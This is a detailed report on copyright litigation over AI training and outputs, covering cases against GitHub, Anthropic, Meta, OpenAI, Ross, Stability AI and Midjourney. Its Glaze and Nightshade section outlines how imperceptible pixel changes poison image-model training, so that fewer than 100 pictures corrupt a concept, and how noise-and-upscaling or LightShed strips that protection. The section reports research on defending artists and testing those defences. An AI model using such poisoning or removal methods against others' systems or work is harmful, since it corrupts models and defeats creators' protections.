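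Lawsuits over a model's outputs face a further difficulty, because a modified copy that recreates the same algorithm usually doesn't infringe copyright. The plaintiffs in *Doe v. GitHub* complained partly of such copies. The models that Meeus and colleagues tested reproduced some functions only in this rewritten form, so copyright doesn't cover part of what a model retains from a programmer's work.

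Yet code owners do enforce their copyright when doing so is easy. GitHub reports processing hundreds of copyright takedown requests a month, although some may concern files other than code. A takedown request takes a form and an email, whereas *Google v. Oracle* took more than ten years. Thin protection seems to discourage programmers from suing because it makes an already uncertain lawsuit more uncertain, not because it persuades them that they have no rights.

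### Customers and sellers

Programmers also use code generators more than anyone else. In a 2025 survey of developers around the world by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, 84 per cent said they used AI tools in their work or planned to. A programmer may use Copilot all day and would lose a useful tool, or be left with a worse one, if the plaintiffs won, whereas an illustrator who loses a commission to an image generator may never have used one.

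A victory for the programmers who sued might also have created work for people using code generators. If every suggestion that resembled existing code needed a notice, someone would have to find the original author and check the licence. CCIA argued that a broad reading of section 1202 would create uncertainty for individuals as well as AI companies. Mullin (2026) described the ruling as a win for internet users and programmers in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, published by EFF, although the losing plaintiffs were themselves programmers.

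Programmers' own use of the tools is the weakest of the five reasons, because people can use a tool without approving of it. In the Stack Overflow survey, 46 per cent of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33 per cent trusted it. Use hasn't prevented lawsuits in other fields either. Many writers use chatbots, and the Authors Guild still sued OpenAI.

The large software companies' stake in AI probably matters more. A long copyright case needs a plaintiff with money. In music and publishing, those plaintiffs are companies that own large catalogues and mostly don't make AI. In software, the companies with the most code and the biggest legal budgets include Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which all sell coding assistants. The Ninth Circuit noted that Microsoft owns GitHub, the largest host of open-source software, and is a major investor in OpenAI. Oracle fought Google over Java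 for more than a decade, but in 2025 it agreed to supply OpenAI with a vast amount of computing power.

The outside briefs in *Doe v. GitHub* follow the same pattern. CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, two technology trade groups, supported the companies. ACT, which represents app developers, supported neither side, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github*. The programmers' support came from publishing, in a brief that STM, an association of scientific publishers, filed with the Authors Guild, the Association of American Publishers and the News/Media Alliance. These groups wanted a strong section 1202 to protect their own members' texts.

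Ownership explains why no software company brought a lawsuit like those of Universal Music or *The New York Times*. It doesn't explain why so few individual programmers sued, since authors and artists did so with help from class-action firms, including the firm that brought the programmers' case. The alignment of interests could weaken now that people can use AI to make working copies of commercial programs.

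### Programmers who do object

The Ninth Circuit lists no outside briefs from open-source organisations, but two such organisations responded when the ruling came out. Duane O'Brien, who runs the Open Source Initiative, the body that approves open-source licences, told Vaughan-Nichols that the judges had settled one narrow question and had not decided whether the companies honoured the licences. O'Brien believes that anyone who builds on open-source code, including AI companies, should keep the notices intact.

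Karen Sandler is a lawyer who heads the Software Freedom Conservancy, the charity that urged projects to leave GitHub in 2022. She warned against reading too much into the decision. The judges had noted that generated code may infringe copyright, and had not ruled on the removal of notices before training.

Open-source groups may have had mixed feelings about the appeal. Their movement grew out of dissatisfaction with proprietary software, and it uses copyright mainly to keep code open. A broad new right to sue anyone whose work resembles existing code could be used against open-source projects too. EFF, which shares much of the movement's outlook, argued against the programmers in court for a similar reason. This is a guess about the groups that stayed out of the appeal, but it fits what O'Brien and Sandler said. Both defended the licences, and neither expressed regret about section 1202.

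Some projects have refused code that AI helped to write. The council of Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned it in April 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics. NetBSD, another operating system, followed a month later with rules that presume AI-generated code is tainted and require written approval before anyone adds it. In 2025 QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another, began declining AI-assisted code because contributors could not vouch for its origin.

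These rules show that some programmers take the copying seriously, but not every rule is a protest. NetBSD and QEMU mainly wanted to avoid the legal risk of accepting other people's code by accident. Other projects allow AI-assisted contributions. Fedora, a much larger Linux project than Gentoo, decided in October 2025 to accept them if people disclose the AI use and take responsibility for the result.

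Some programmers also see themselves as on the artists' side. *Programmers and artists share the same fight against generative AI*, a May 2026 essay by Witiko, treats code as a form of art with its own history and culture, which people keep alive by reading, writing and sharing code. Witiko writes that employers now push programmers to generate code instead, and that those who enjoyed the craft are turning into managers who slowly lose the ability to do it. This complaint doesn't concern a licence or a missing notice, and it is hard to see what legal claim a lawyer could base on it.

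Witiko also says that programmers have trouble getting others to listen. Video game studios hesitate to admit using AI because players have punished studios that did. When Witiko explains the programmers' position to friends outside the industry, they show some sympathy over the layoffs but are usually indifferent, and some think that programming was an overpriced service whose time had come. Artists are not obvious allies either, since programmers built the generators that artists are fighting.

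## Why do books and news account for most of the lawsuits?

Unlike the GitHub programmers, authors and news publishers sold their works and had usually registered them, and many had a publisher or a class-action firm to pay for a case. Authors also had evidence that AI companies had downloaded their books from pirate sites. That evidence led to the largest payment so far, $1.5 billion from Anthropic, even though the judge had ruled that training on the books was lawful.

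### Why a book is easy to sue over

Copyright owners can usually get statutory damages only if they registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of publication. Publishers routinely register most commercial books, and newspapers register their issues in batches. Since 2024 the Copyright Office has let publishers register a month of updates to a news website in one application.

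Copyright owners who registered in time can claim between $750 and $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. This helps authors a great deal, because the provable loss from one pirated copy may be no more than the price of an ebook.

Books are also well suited to class actions. Each has a title, an identifying number and usually an entry in the copyright register, so lawyers can list the works in the class. News publishers have less need to share legal costs. The New York Times reported spending about $11 million on its AI litigation in 2024, which few novelists or programmers could afford.

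Pirate libraries keep catalogues, which made the copying easy to trace. In September 2023 The Atlantic published a search tool that let authors check whether their books were in Books3, the pirated collection in the Pile. The lawsuits then forced companies to hand over internal messages, including one in which a Meta engineer wrote that downloading pirated files on a company laptop didn't feel right. The programmers who sued GitHub had to get Copilot to reproduce their code, whereas an author could show that a company had copied a book without relying on its model's output.

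### Bartz v. Anthropic

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. The company had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. It kept both sets in a central digital library, which it drew on to train Claude.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled on each use separately. He held that training was fair use, because Anthropic had copied the books to build a system that writes new text, and the authors had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of their work. According to Cleary Gottlieb, he called the technology "spectacularly" transformative. He also found that scanning the printed books was fair use, since Anthropic had bought them and only replaced each paper copy with a digital one.

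Anthropic had kept its pirated books as a permanent, general-purpose library, even after deciding that it would never train on some of them. Alsup doubted that this could be fair use and sent the claim to trial. A company could therefore train on a book lawfully and still owe damages for how it had obtained the book.

In July Alsup certified a class covering books that Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. To qualify, a book needed an identifying number and a timely US copyright registration. Lawyers removed duplicates and books that didn't qualify, which left about 482,000 books out of the seven million copies. Owners who had never registered their books, including many foreign and self-published authors, received nothing.

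Within weeks, Anthropic agreed to settle by paying $1.5 billion and destroying the pirated files. In return, the class gave up its claims over past copying of the listed books. The settlement does not license any future training, and authors can still sue if Claude reproduces their work.

### What Anthropic risked at trial

$1.5 billion for 482,000 books is about $3,110 a book, before lawyers' fees and costs. The table shows what other awards would have cost Anthropic.

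| Award per book | Total for 482,000 books |
|---|---|
| $750, the normal minimum | $362 million |
| $3,110, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the maximum if the infringement was not wilful | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum if it was wilful | $72.3 billion |

The settlement is about four times the minimum award and about 2 per cent of the maximum. A trial would have been cheaper for Anthropic only if it had won or the jury had awarded less than $3,110 a book on average. An award of $27,000 a book, which a jury could have made without finding the infringement wilful, would have used up the $13 billion that Anthropic raised from investors in September 2025, three months before the trial was due.

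The authors had reasons to settle too. An appeals court might have broken up the class or disagreed with Alsup about the pirated library, and another judge in the same court had already taken a different view of piracy.

Anthropic could have bought all 482,000 books for about $7 million, assuming $15 a copy, and scanned them, which Alsup considered fair use. It settled for roughly 200 times that amount.

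Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. By then authors or publishers had claimed about 91 per cent of the books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). She rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' share too large, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026).

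The administrators of the Anthropic Copyright Settlement expected to send the first payments in the week of 23 November 2026. These cover about 70 per cent of the award for each book, and the rest is due after Anthropic makes its final payment into the fund. If an author and a publisher disagree about how to split the money, a court-appointed official can decide, and payment for that book moves to a later round.

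### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vincent Chhabria decided a similar case that 13 authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey, had brought against Meta. Meta had also taken books from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Chhabria found the training "highly transformative" and ruled for Meta.

Chhabria called two of the authors' arguments "clear losers". The first was that Llama could reproduce their books, but testers could not get more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book out of it. The second was that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria held that authors have no right to control the market for a transformative use of their work, and he saw the licence market as theoretical anyway.

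The result on memorisation depended on whose books were in the case. Cooper and colleagues recovered a whole *Harry Potter* novel from one of Meta's models, so that book's copyright owner would have had much better evidence than these 13 authors.

Alsup had treated the pirated library as a separate use, but Chhabria regarded the downloads as a step towards training. Since the training was transformative and the authors had not shown harm to their sales, he concluded that the source of the books did "not move the needle". He left open a narrower claim that Meta had distributed books to other people while downloading them through a file-sharing network.

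### The market dilution argument

Chhabria thought the authors had missed a better argument, market dilution. For example, if a company trains a model on thousands of romance novels and its users then generate thousands of new ones, human romance novelists may sell fewer books because readers have more to choose from.

Chhabria expected this argument to win many cases. He thought the danger was greatest for typical romance and spy novels. AI books would do little harm to Agatha Christie's sales, in his view, but could stop the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. The 13 authors lost because they barely raised the point and offered no evidence for it, while Meta's expert had examined sales of their books and found no effect from Llama. Chhabria stressed that his decision bound only those 13 people and did not make Meta's training lawful in general.

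Alsup had rejected the same argument in *Bartz*. He compared the authors' complaint to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well could lead to competing books. Chhabria found the comparison poor because an AI model lets one person quickly produce what would take many trained writers years.

Causation is also hard to prove under this theory. If sales of romance novels fell after chatbots arrived, authors would have to separate the effect of AI from other changes in the market, then show that training on their protected books made a difference. If a model trained only on out-of-copyright fiction and licensed text could write romances just as well, the harm would come from the technology rather than the copying.

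Many lawyers and academics are still sceptical of dilution. In *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, the law professor Sag calls it speculation about collective harm, although copyright protects individual works, and he expects it to be impossible to prove. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, a law review article, criticises the Copyright Office for endorsing a theory that courts had not tested. Edward Lee, another law professor, told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that Chhabria's remarks on dilution were dicta, comments that were not needed to decide the case and do not bind other judges.

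Rights holders have tried to supply the missing evidence in the cases against OpenAI. Copyhype quotes a publishers' brief citing a Microsoft employee who had concluded that the economic victims of language models included authors who could no longer sell books because of "so many substitutive AI-generated books". This shows that someone inside a defendant company took the theory seriously, but a court would probably still want sales figures.

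### The New York cases against OpenAI

Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan is now hearing the main test of these arguments, the merged suits against OpenAI and Microsoft. The plaintiffs include a proposed class of authors, led by the Authors Guild, and news organisations such as The New York Times, the Daily News, Ziff Davis and The Intercept. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide without a trial whether the training was fair use. Sag notes that Stein's ruling will be the first anywhere on news publishers' claims.

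The sums at stake could be larger than in *Bartz*. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the news publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works and want damages for each article. At $750 each, that would be $8.1 billion. But US law counts all the parts of a compilation as one work for statutory damages, so the total could be much lower if Stein treated a day's newspaper as a single work.

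Unlike the *Bartz* authors, the news publishers complain about outputs as well as training. OpenAI answered that copying is rare. Its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). But OpenAI chose the expert, and even at that rate, 500 million chats a day would produce about 600 copies a day.

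The dispute also concerns retrieval. A chatbot that answers a question about this morning's news usually searches the web, copies the articles it finds into the model's input and writes an answer from them. The news publishers argue in a 76-page brief that neither retrieval nor training is fair use, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). They also deny that putting articles online gave OpenAI implied permission to use them.

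The publishers' claim over retrieval seems stronger than their claim over training. Training on a ten-year-old article teaches a model about language and the world, but an answer drawn from today's article serves the reader in much the same way as the article. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side, told Stein that the training was probably fair use but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. Sag, who thinks training is clearly transformative, accepts that producing a direct substitute for a particular source could count against OpenAI.

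Licence fees are also disputed. Chhabria called the market for training licences theoretical in 2025, but news companies have been selling access for years. The Copyright Alliance told Stein that licensing markets are robust, citing OpenAI's 2023 deals with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer, among others. Sag replies that such deals prove only that a company will pay for valuable material it can't easily get. He argues that clearing rights for the whole internet is impossible, because finding and paying each of hundreds of millions of people would cost more than their permission is worth.

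That is a good reason not to require licences from every blogger, but a weaker reason to let OpenAI use The New York Times without paying, since OpenAI knows whom to ask for a licence. Stein may still follow Chhabria's reasoning and hold that if the use is transformative, the law does not recognise the unpaid fee as a loss.

Writers' groups have filed outside briefs on both sides. Hendrix lists publishers' and record companies' associations and actors' and writers' unions on the plaintiffs' side, while literary translators filed a brief about their livelihoods. OpenAI has the support of technology companies, the American Library Association and Authors Alliance, a group for writers who want their work to circulate widely.

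The authors and the companies had finished their written arguments by 24 November 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026). Stein had not yet scheduled a hearing. Two orders earlier that year had narrowed the claims, according to OpenAI, but neither decided whether the training was fair use.

### The Justice Department backs OpenAI

On 1 September 2026, in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice urged Judge Stein to hold that training language models on copyrighted text is fair use. A federal statute lets the department present the government's views in any case without the judge's permission, but the judge need not accept them.

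The department first made the argument Alsup had accepted, that a model learns patterns from text and does not republish it. It then argued that if training required licences, only the largest technology companies could afford them, and most of the fees would go to old media companies with the biggest archives. Small publishers, it said, could use AI tools to compete with those companies. It also warned that obstacles to AI development would weaken national security and help foreign rivals.

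The argument about competition is reasonable, but it concerns policy more than copyright. Large archives do attract large fees, as the music catalogues in other disputes show, but making the same material free also helps OpenAI and Microsoft, which are large companies. The department acknowledged that publishers could still sell access to paywalled and up-to-the-minute content whether or not training is fair use.

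The department called Chhabria's reasoning on market dilution "deeply flawed", according to IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026). It objected that the theory bases harm on works that don't infringe anything, according to the summary in ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld's *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (2026). That put the department at odds with the Copyright Office.

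Fischer and Flynn (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the filing surprised other parts of the government. Twelve House Democrats later accused the department of failing to consult the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office. A judge might therefore give the filing less weight than a position the government's copyright specialists had agreed on.

The department limited its argument to training on written works and did not defend outputs that copy protected text. Sag, in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, thinks it was right to separate the two issues. Even if Stein accepts the department's whole argument, the news publishers could still win their claims about retrieval or verbatim answers.

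### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The only American appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use reached the opposite conclusion, in a case about a smaller and simpler system. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, sold a search tool for lawyers. It competed with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database, and advertised itself as an alternative.

*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, which Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the three judges, describes how a contractor produced about 25,000 practice memos to train Ross's tool. Each memo had a legal question and several passages from court decisions, labelled by how well they answered it. The contractor based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a case. The trial judge found that Ross had infringed 2,243 of the headnotes.

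On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld that ruling. The judges held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair, because Ross had used them for a very similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with their owner. They called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross's tool showed customers only passages from public court decisions, never the headnotes, so Thomson Reuters won on the training copies alone.

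Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, published by the Copyright Alliance, read the decision as a warning to companies such as OpenAI. But Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, had pointed out before the hearing how far the facts differ from the chatbot cases. Ross's system did not generate text, the headnotes are less creative than novels, and the two products competed directly. Some law firms had switched from Westlaw to Ross, whereas owners of book copyrights usually need something like market dilution to show harm.

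Others think the judges were wrong even about headnotes. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises how they applied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. A one-sentence summary of a legal rule may come close to that.

Ross had also pointed the judges to the Justice Department's filing. Thomson Reuters replied that the filing did not support Ross, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*, and the judges ruled against Ross later that month. Their decision does not bind Stein, whose court is in a different circuit, but he can consider it.

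### Piracy or training?

Anthropic's payment was for pirating books. Alsup would have let the company train on the same books without a licence if it had bought them. Thomson Reuters won a ruling against Ross over training that involved no pirate library, but Ross was a direct competitor and has since gone out of business. No court has yet ordered the developer of a large language model to pay authors or publishers for training itself.

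Even the rule about piracy is unsettled. Because Anthropic settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's decision to treat the pirated library separately. Lee told senators that he disagreed with Alsup on this point too. Sag would ask instead whether a company avoided a market where it could reasonably have bought the books. Publishers were not generally selling digital collections for training at the time, so the answer may depend on whether buying and scanning millions of printed books was realistic. Stein will probably have to consider this, since the authors say OpenAI also took books from Library Genesis.

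Piracy helps explain why there are so many book suits. Authors sued Apple and Salesforce over collections of pirated books in September and October 2025, just after lawyers had learned how much such a claim could be worth. Piracy explains much less about the news suits, because the articles came mostly from publishers' own websites. The publishers sued because they feared losing readers and licence fees, and because they could afford to.

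AI companies can avoid another case like *Bartz* by buying books and scanning them, which will make authors' future claims harder to win. This won't work for news, because a chatbot needs current articles to answer questions about current events. Judge Stein's decision on retrieval will therefore matter more to news publishers than to authors.

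## Why did lawsuits over images go differently for artists, photo agencies and film studios?

Image owners have done less well in lawsuits than authors did in *Bartz*. Artists objected mainly to generators that imitate their style, which copyright doesn't protect. The photo agency Getty Images had better evidence of copying, but its first trial was in London and the training had happened outside the UK. Film studios probably have the strongest claim, because characters such as Yoda are easy to recognise in a generator's output. None of these cases has yet produced an American ruling on whether training an image generator is fair use.

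### The illustrators' protest

The British company Stability AI released its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in August 2022. The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) quotes an internal chat from that June in which staff predicted that people would object to the unpaid use of their work "when they perceive it to threaten their livelihoods". Even if the training turned out to be legal, they wrote, "there is going to be a ton of noise over it".

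Public controversy began within weeks of Stable Diffusion's release. Anyone could download the model and put a living artist's name in a request. By September, one public search site had recorded about 93,000 requests that named Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of dragons and battles, and about 2,000 that named Picasso. Around the same time, an image made with Midjourney, a rival generator, won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair.

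Users could also fine-tune the model, that is, train it a little further on a few chosen pictures. One engineering student did this with 32 illustrations by the American artist Hollie Mengert and published the resulting model for others to use. Mengert had drawn many of them for clients such as Disney, and pointed out that she couldn't have given permission even if the student had asked.

A search tool called Have I Been Trained? let artists look for their own pictures in LAION-5B, a year before The Atlantic did the same for books. In November the art-sharing site DeviantArt launched a generator and at first expected members to opt out one by one if they didn't want AI developers to use their work. It reversed the default within a day.

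The largest protest took place in December on ArtStation, where artists who work on games and films show their portfolios to employers. AI pictures had begun to appear on the page that promotes popular work, so artists posted the same placard, a crossed-out "AI" with the words "No to AI generated images". Because the site ranked pictures by popularity, the placards soon filled that page.

ArtStation removed some of the artists' protest images for breaking its rules and declined to ban AI pictures. It then added a "NoAI" tag, which artists could use to forbid developers from training on their work. The tag worked only if developers chose to respect it.

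### Glaze and Nightshade

Some artists looked for a technical defence. In March 2023 Ben Zhao's laboratory at the University of Chicago released Glaze, a free program that makes a picture harder to imitate. Glaze chooses a very different style, such as Van Gogh's, and makes a copy of the picture in that style. It then makes changes to the original's pixels that are hard to see, until an image model's software processes the original as if it were the copy. A model fine-tuned on these pictures learns the wrong style. Zhao's team asked more than 1,000 artists to judge the results and reported that Glaze disrupted imitation over 92 per cent of the time.

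The same laboratory released Nightshade in January 2024. Unlike Glaze, which protects one artist's style, Nightshade damages the model for everyone who uses it. A treated picture of a dog still looks like a dog to people, but a model trained on it learns to associate "dog" with something like a cat. In the laboratory's tests, fewer than 100 treated pictures could make one version of Stable Diffusion produce the wrong images for a single word. The laboratory wanted to make scraping without permission expensive enough that developers would prefer to pay for a licence.

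In June 2024 Robert Hönig, Javier Rando, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr reported that ordinary software could often defeat Glaze and two similar tools. Their best method added a little random noise to a protected picture and then ran it through a standard program for enlarging images, which redrew the picture without most of the protection. People often judged imitations made from these pictures to be as good as imitations of unprotected work. Zhao's team released a more resistant version of Glaze the same month.

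In 2025 researchers from Cambridge, Darmstadt and San Antonio presented LightShed, a tool that detected pictures treated with Nightshade 99.98 per cent of the time and could remove much of the treatment.

Both tools probably still deter careless imitators. But an imitator can keep a copy of a published picture until someone finds a way to remove the protection. The tools also don't protect pictures that developers had already collected by 2022.

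### Andersen v. Stability AI

In January 2023 three artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in San Francisco. They wanted to represent a class of other artists and hired the law firm that filed the GitHub suit. According to Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI*, they claimed, among other things, that pictures generated "in the style" of the artists infringed their copyrights.

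A claim to own an artistic style was always going to struggle. An American judge explained why in 1972. Picasso could hold the copyright in a Cubist portrait of three women, but any other artist could paint three women in a Cubist style as long as they didn't copy his portrait. Otherwise, the first Impressionist could have charged all the others for using the style.

The boundary between style and protected expression isn't perfectly sharp. In 1987 the illustrator Saul Steinberg won a case against Columbia Pictures over a film poster that resembled a famous *New Yorker* cover he had drawn, and the judge called style one ingredient of expression. But the poster had also copied the cover's layout and particular buildings. The case helps an artist if an output closely resembles one of their pictures, but much less if it only borrows their general manner.

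In his first ruling, in October 2023, Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the case. He dismissed McKernan's and Ortiz's copyright claims because they had not registered the works they were suing over. Andersen had registered 16 collections, and he let her sue Stability for copying them in training. Fenwick's *Artist's Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward* notes that he was sceptical of the artists' broadest argument, that every output infringes if the training did. He also dismissed the right of publicity claims because the artists had not shown that the companies used their names in advertising, according to Crowell & Moring's *California Federal Court Trims Lawsuit Against Stability AI, Midjourney, and DeviantArt* (2023).

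The artists rewrote their complaint and recruited more plaintiffs, including Rutkowski. In August 2024 Orrick let copyright claims continue against Stability, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway AI, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts the plaintiffs allege are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim, so The Art Newspaper (2024) was wrong to report that Orrick had ruled the companies were violating artists' rights.

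Two of the surviving arguments concern the model itself. The artists say that Stable Diffusion is an infringing copy because it contains their pictures in a transformed form, and that anyone who distributes the model therefore distributes the pictures. According to JIPEL, a law journal at New York University, Orrick found both arguments plausible. Both depend on whether the model contains the artists' protected work in some form, a question he left for summary judgment, when a judge can decide a case on the evidence without a trial.

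The artists have come closest to protecting style with a claim about trade dress, the distinctive look that tells customers who made a product. Midjourney's founder had shared a list of more than 4,700 artists whose styles the program could imitate, and five plaintiffs said customers might think they had endorsed the program. IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024) quotes Judge Orrick's view that artists have no protection over "simple, cartoony drawings" or "gritty fantasy paintings". He still let the claim continue, because he had to consider every element of each artist's look together with Midjourney's use of the artists' names. A company could probably avoid such a claim by keeping artists' names out of its publicity, even if its users kept imitating those artists.

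The *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026) from January lists eight artists as plaintiffs. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, Orrick soon afterwards granted most of Andersen's request for more time and moved the summary judgment hearing from November 2026 to 17 February 2027, more than four years after the case began. Even if the artists won completely on training, style imitation could continue, because a developer could train a model on licensed pictures and let users describe Rutkowski's dragons in words.

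### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Getty Images licenses photographs to newspapers, advertisers and other customers. In January 2023 it accused Stability of scraping about 12 million links from its websites. It sued in London and then in the United States.

Getty had unusually good evidence that its pictures had been used to train Stable Diffusion. Every unlicensed picture on its websites carries a grey watermark with the Getty or iStock name, and early versions of the model sometimes produced new pictures with a distorted version of it. Justice Joanna Smith, who heard the English case, reasoned that this could only happen if the training data included Getty's watermarked pictures. Staff at Stability had also discussed the watermarks in internal messages.

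Near the end of the trial in June 2025, Getty dropped its main claim, that Stability AI had infringed copyright by training its model on Getty's pictures. An English court can rule only on copying that happens in the United Kingdom, and after hearing the witnesses, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training there. It also dropped its claim about outputs, because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed pictures, which gave Getty most of what it could have won on that claim.

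Getty then relied on an English rule against importing an "infringing copy", which can include an article made abroad if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article, and that people in Britain had downloaded it, perhaps millions of times.

In her judgment of 4 November 2025, Smith partly agreed. She held that an article can be intangible, like a software file, and that a download counts as an import. But she also held that a model that has never stored or reproduced any of the works isn't a copy of them. Getty had accepted that Stable Diffusion stored no copies of its photographs. The answer might be different if a claimant could show that a model had memorised a particular photograph, a question Orrick has left open in California.

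If Smith's ruling stands, a company can train a model abroad on British photographs and then offer it for download in Britain without infringing copyright there, as long as the model contains no copies.

Getty did win a small part of its trade mark claim. Smith found that some early versions of Stable Diffusion had infringed the iStock marks when people used them through Stability's own services, and that version 2 had infringed the Getty marks. She based this on three example pictures and couldn't tell how often this had happened to real users. For later versions, nobody had produced evidence that any British user had generated either watermark. She called her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope" and refused to award additional damages.

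In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the import rule, which no court had previously applied to an AI model. The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) also records that she wanted the order to state that Getty had abandoned the training and output claims, so that people wouldn't later say an English court had decided them. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026. Because Getty gave up the training claim, the appeal can't decide whether training in Britain would be lawful.

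Getty's American case has only recently begun to move. Getty sued in Delaware in February 2023, but Stability disputed the court's jurisdiction, and Getty refiled in San Francisco in August 2025. In April 2026 Judge Trina Thompson let most of the claims continue, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Getty Images Stability AI Ruling 2026* (2026). She dismissed one claim under section 1202, the law the GitHub programmers had used, but gave Getty a chance to rewrite it. Getty's complaint was almost the opposite of the programmers', since it objected that Stable Diffusion put Getty's name on pictures Getty had never owned.

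Getty plans to use the English court's findings of fact in its American case, according to the law firm Travers Smith. The English trial may therefore still help Getty prove that its photographs were in the training data, which could win the case in the United States.

### The film studios and Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in Los Angeles in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. Their cases depend on characters, which copyright law treats very differently from style.

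In a 2015 case about replica Batmobiles, the federal appeals court that covers California set out a three-part test for when copyright protects a character. The character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, be recognisable as the same character wherever it appears, and be especially distinctive. The protection extends beyond any single drawing or scene.

Film studios avoid the difficulty that the artists face because copyright can protect a character but not a style. Midjourney may take nothing that Rutkowski owns when it draws a new battle in his style, but it copies Yoda even if it draws him in crayon. Disney doesn't have to find the film frame that the model learned from.

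The studios could also collect evidence by typing prompts into the image generator. Naraghi, a lawyer who summarised the complaint, gives "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX" as an example of a prompt that produced a plain copy. The studios say that even a request for a "superhero fight scene", which named no character, produced Spider-Man.

That second example matters because Midjourney blames its users. In its answer, summarised in Mishcon de Reya's *Generative AI*, the company described its service as an instrument that makes pictures under its users' direction. That argument is weaker when the user didn't ask for the character. Midjourney also argued fair use and complained that the studios had never used its procedure for removing infringing pictures. The studios also point to Midjourney's "Explore" page, where the company itself displayed pictures of their characters.

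Before suing, the studios asked Midjourney to add technical measures to stop it generating their characters. They say it released newer versions instead. Such filters are practical for a list of famous characters, and Stability blocked prompts in the Getty case. A filter for an artist's overall style would be much harder to define.

The studios' approach has a drawback. Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* points out that outputs vary, so a court may have to judge each one separately for similarity and fair use. That would be hard for a class of thousands of artists but manageable for studios with a list of well-known characters.

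Shumaker's *AI Copyright Showdown* notes that highly recognisable outputs may infringe even if courts accept the training as fair use. The studios are suing over both the training and the outputs. In September 2026 a magistrate judge approved a procedure under which Midjourney must copy all the images and video used to train versions 4 to 8 into storage that the studios' lawyers control (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image*, 2026).

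Midjourney has tried to turn the studios' own use of AI against them. It asked for documents about that use and for the prompts that had failed to produce the pictures in the complaint. A high failure rate would suggest that ordinary users seldom see a copy, which is also OpenAI's argument about news articles. *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026) reports that a judge refused in June 2026. Grant (2026), in *Midjourney strikes back*, reported that the company had asked for a review of the ruling.

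Midjourney is also asking the court to reject the claims that hold it responsible for what its users do. In March 2026 the Supreme Court limited when internet service providers are liable for their customers' copyright infringement. MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026) describes Midjourney's argument that the studios haven't alleged the active encouragement the law now requires. The studios replied that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Even if Midjourney wins this argument, the studios can still claim that the company itself copied and displayed their characters.

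### Ownership, money and location

Film studios routinely register their films, but registration is slow and expensive for illustrators, who may post hundreds of drawings a year. When Andersen sued, photographers could register up to 750 pictures in one application, but illustrators had no comparable option for published drawings. Andersen was better placed than the other two artists because she had registered collections of comics, much as an author registers a book.

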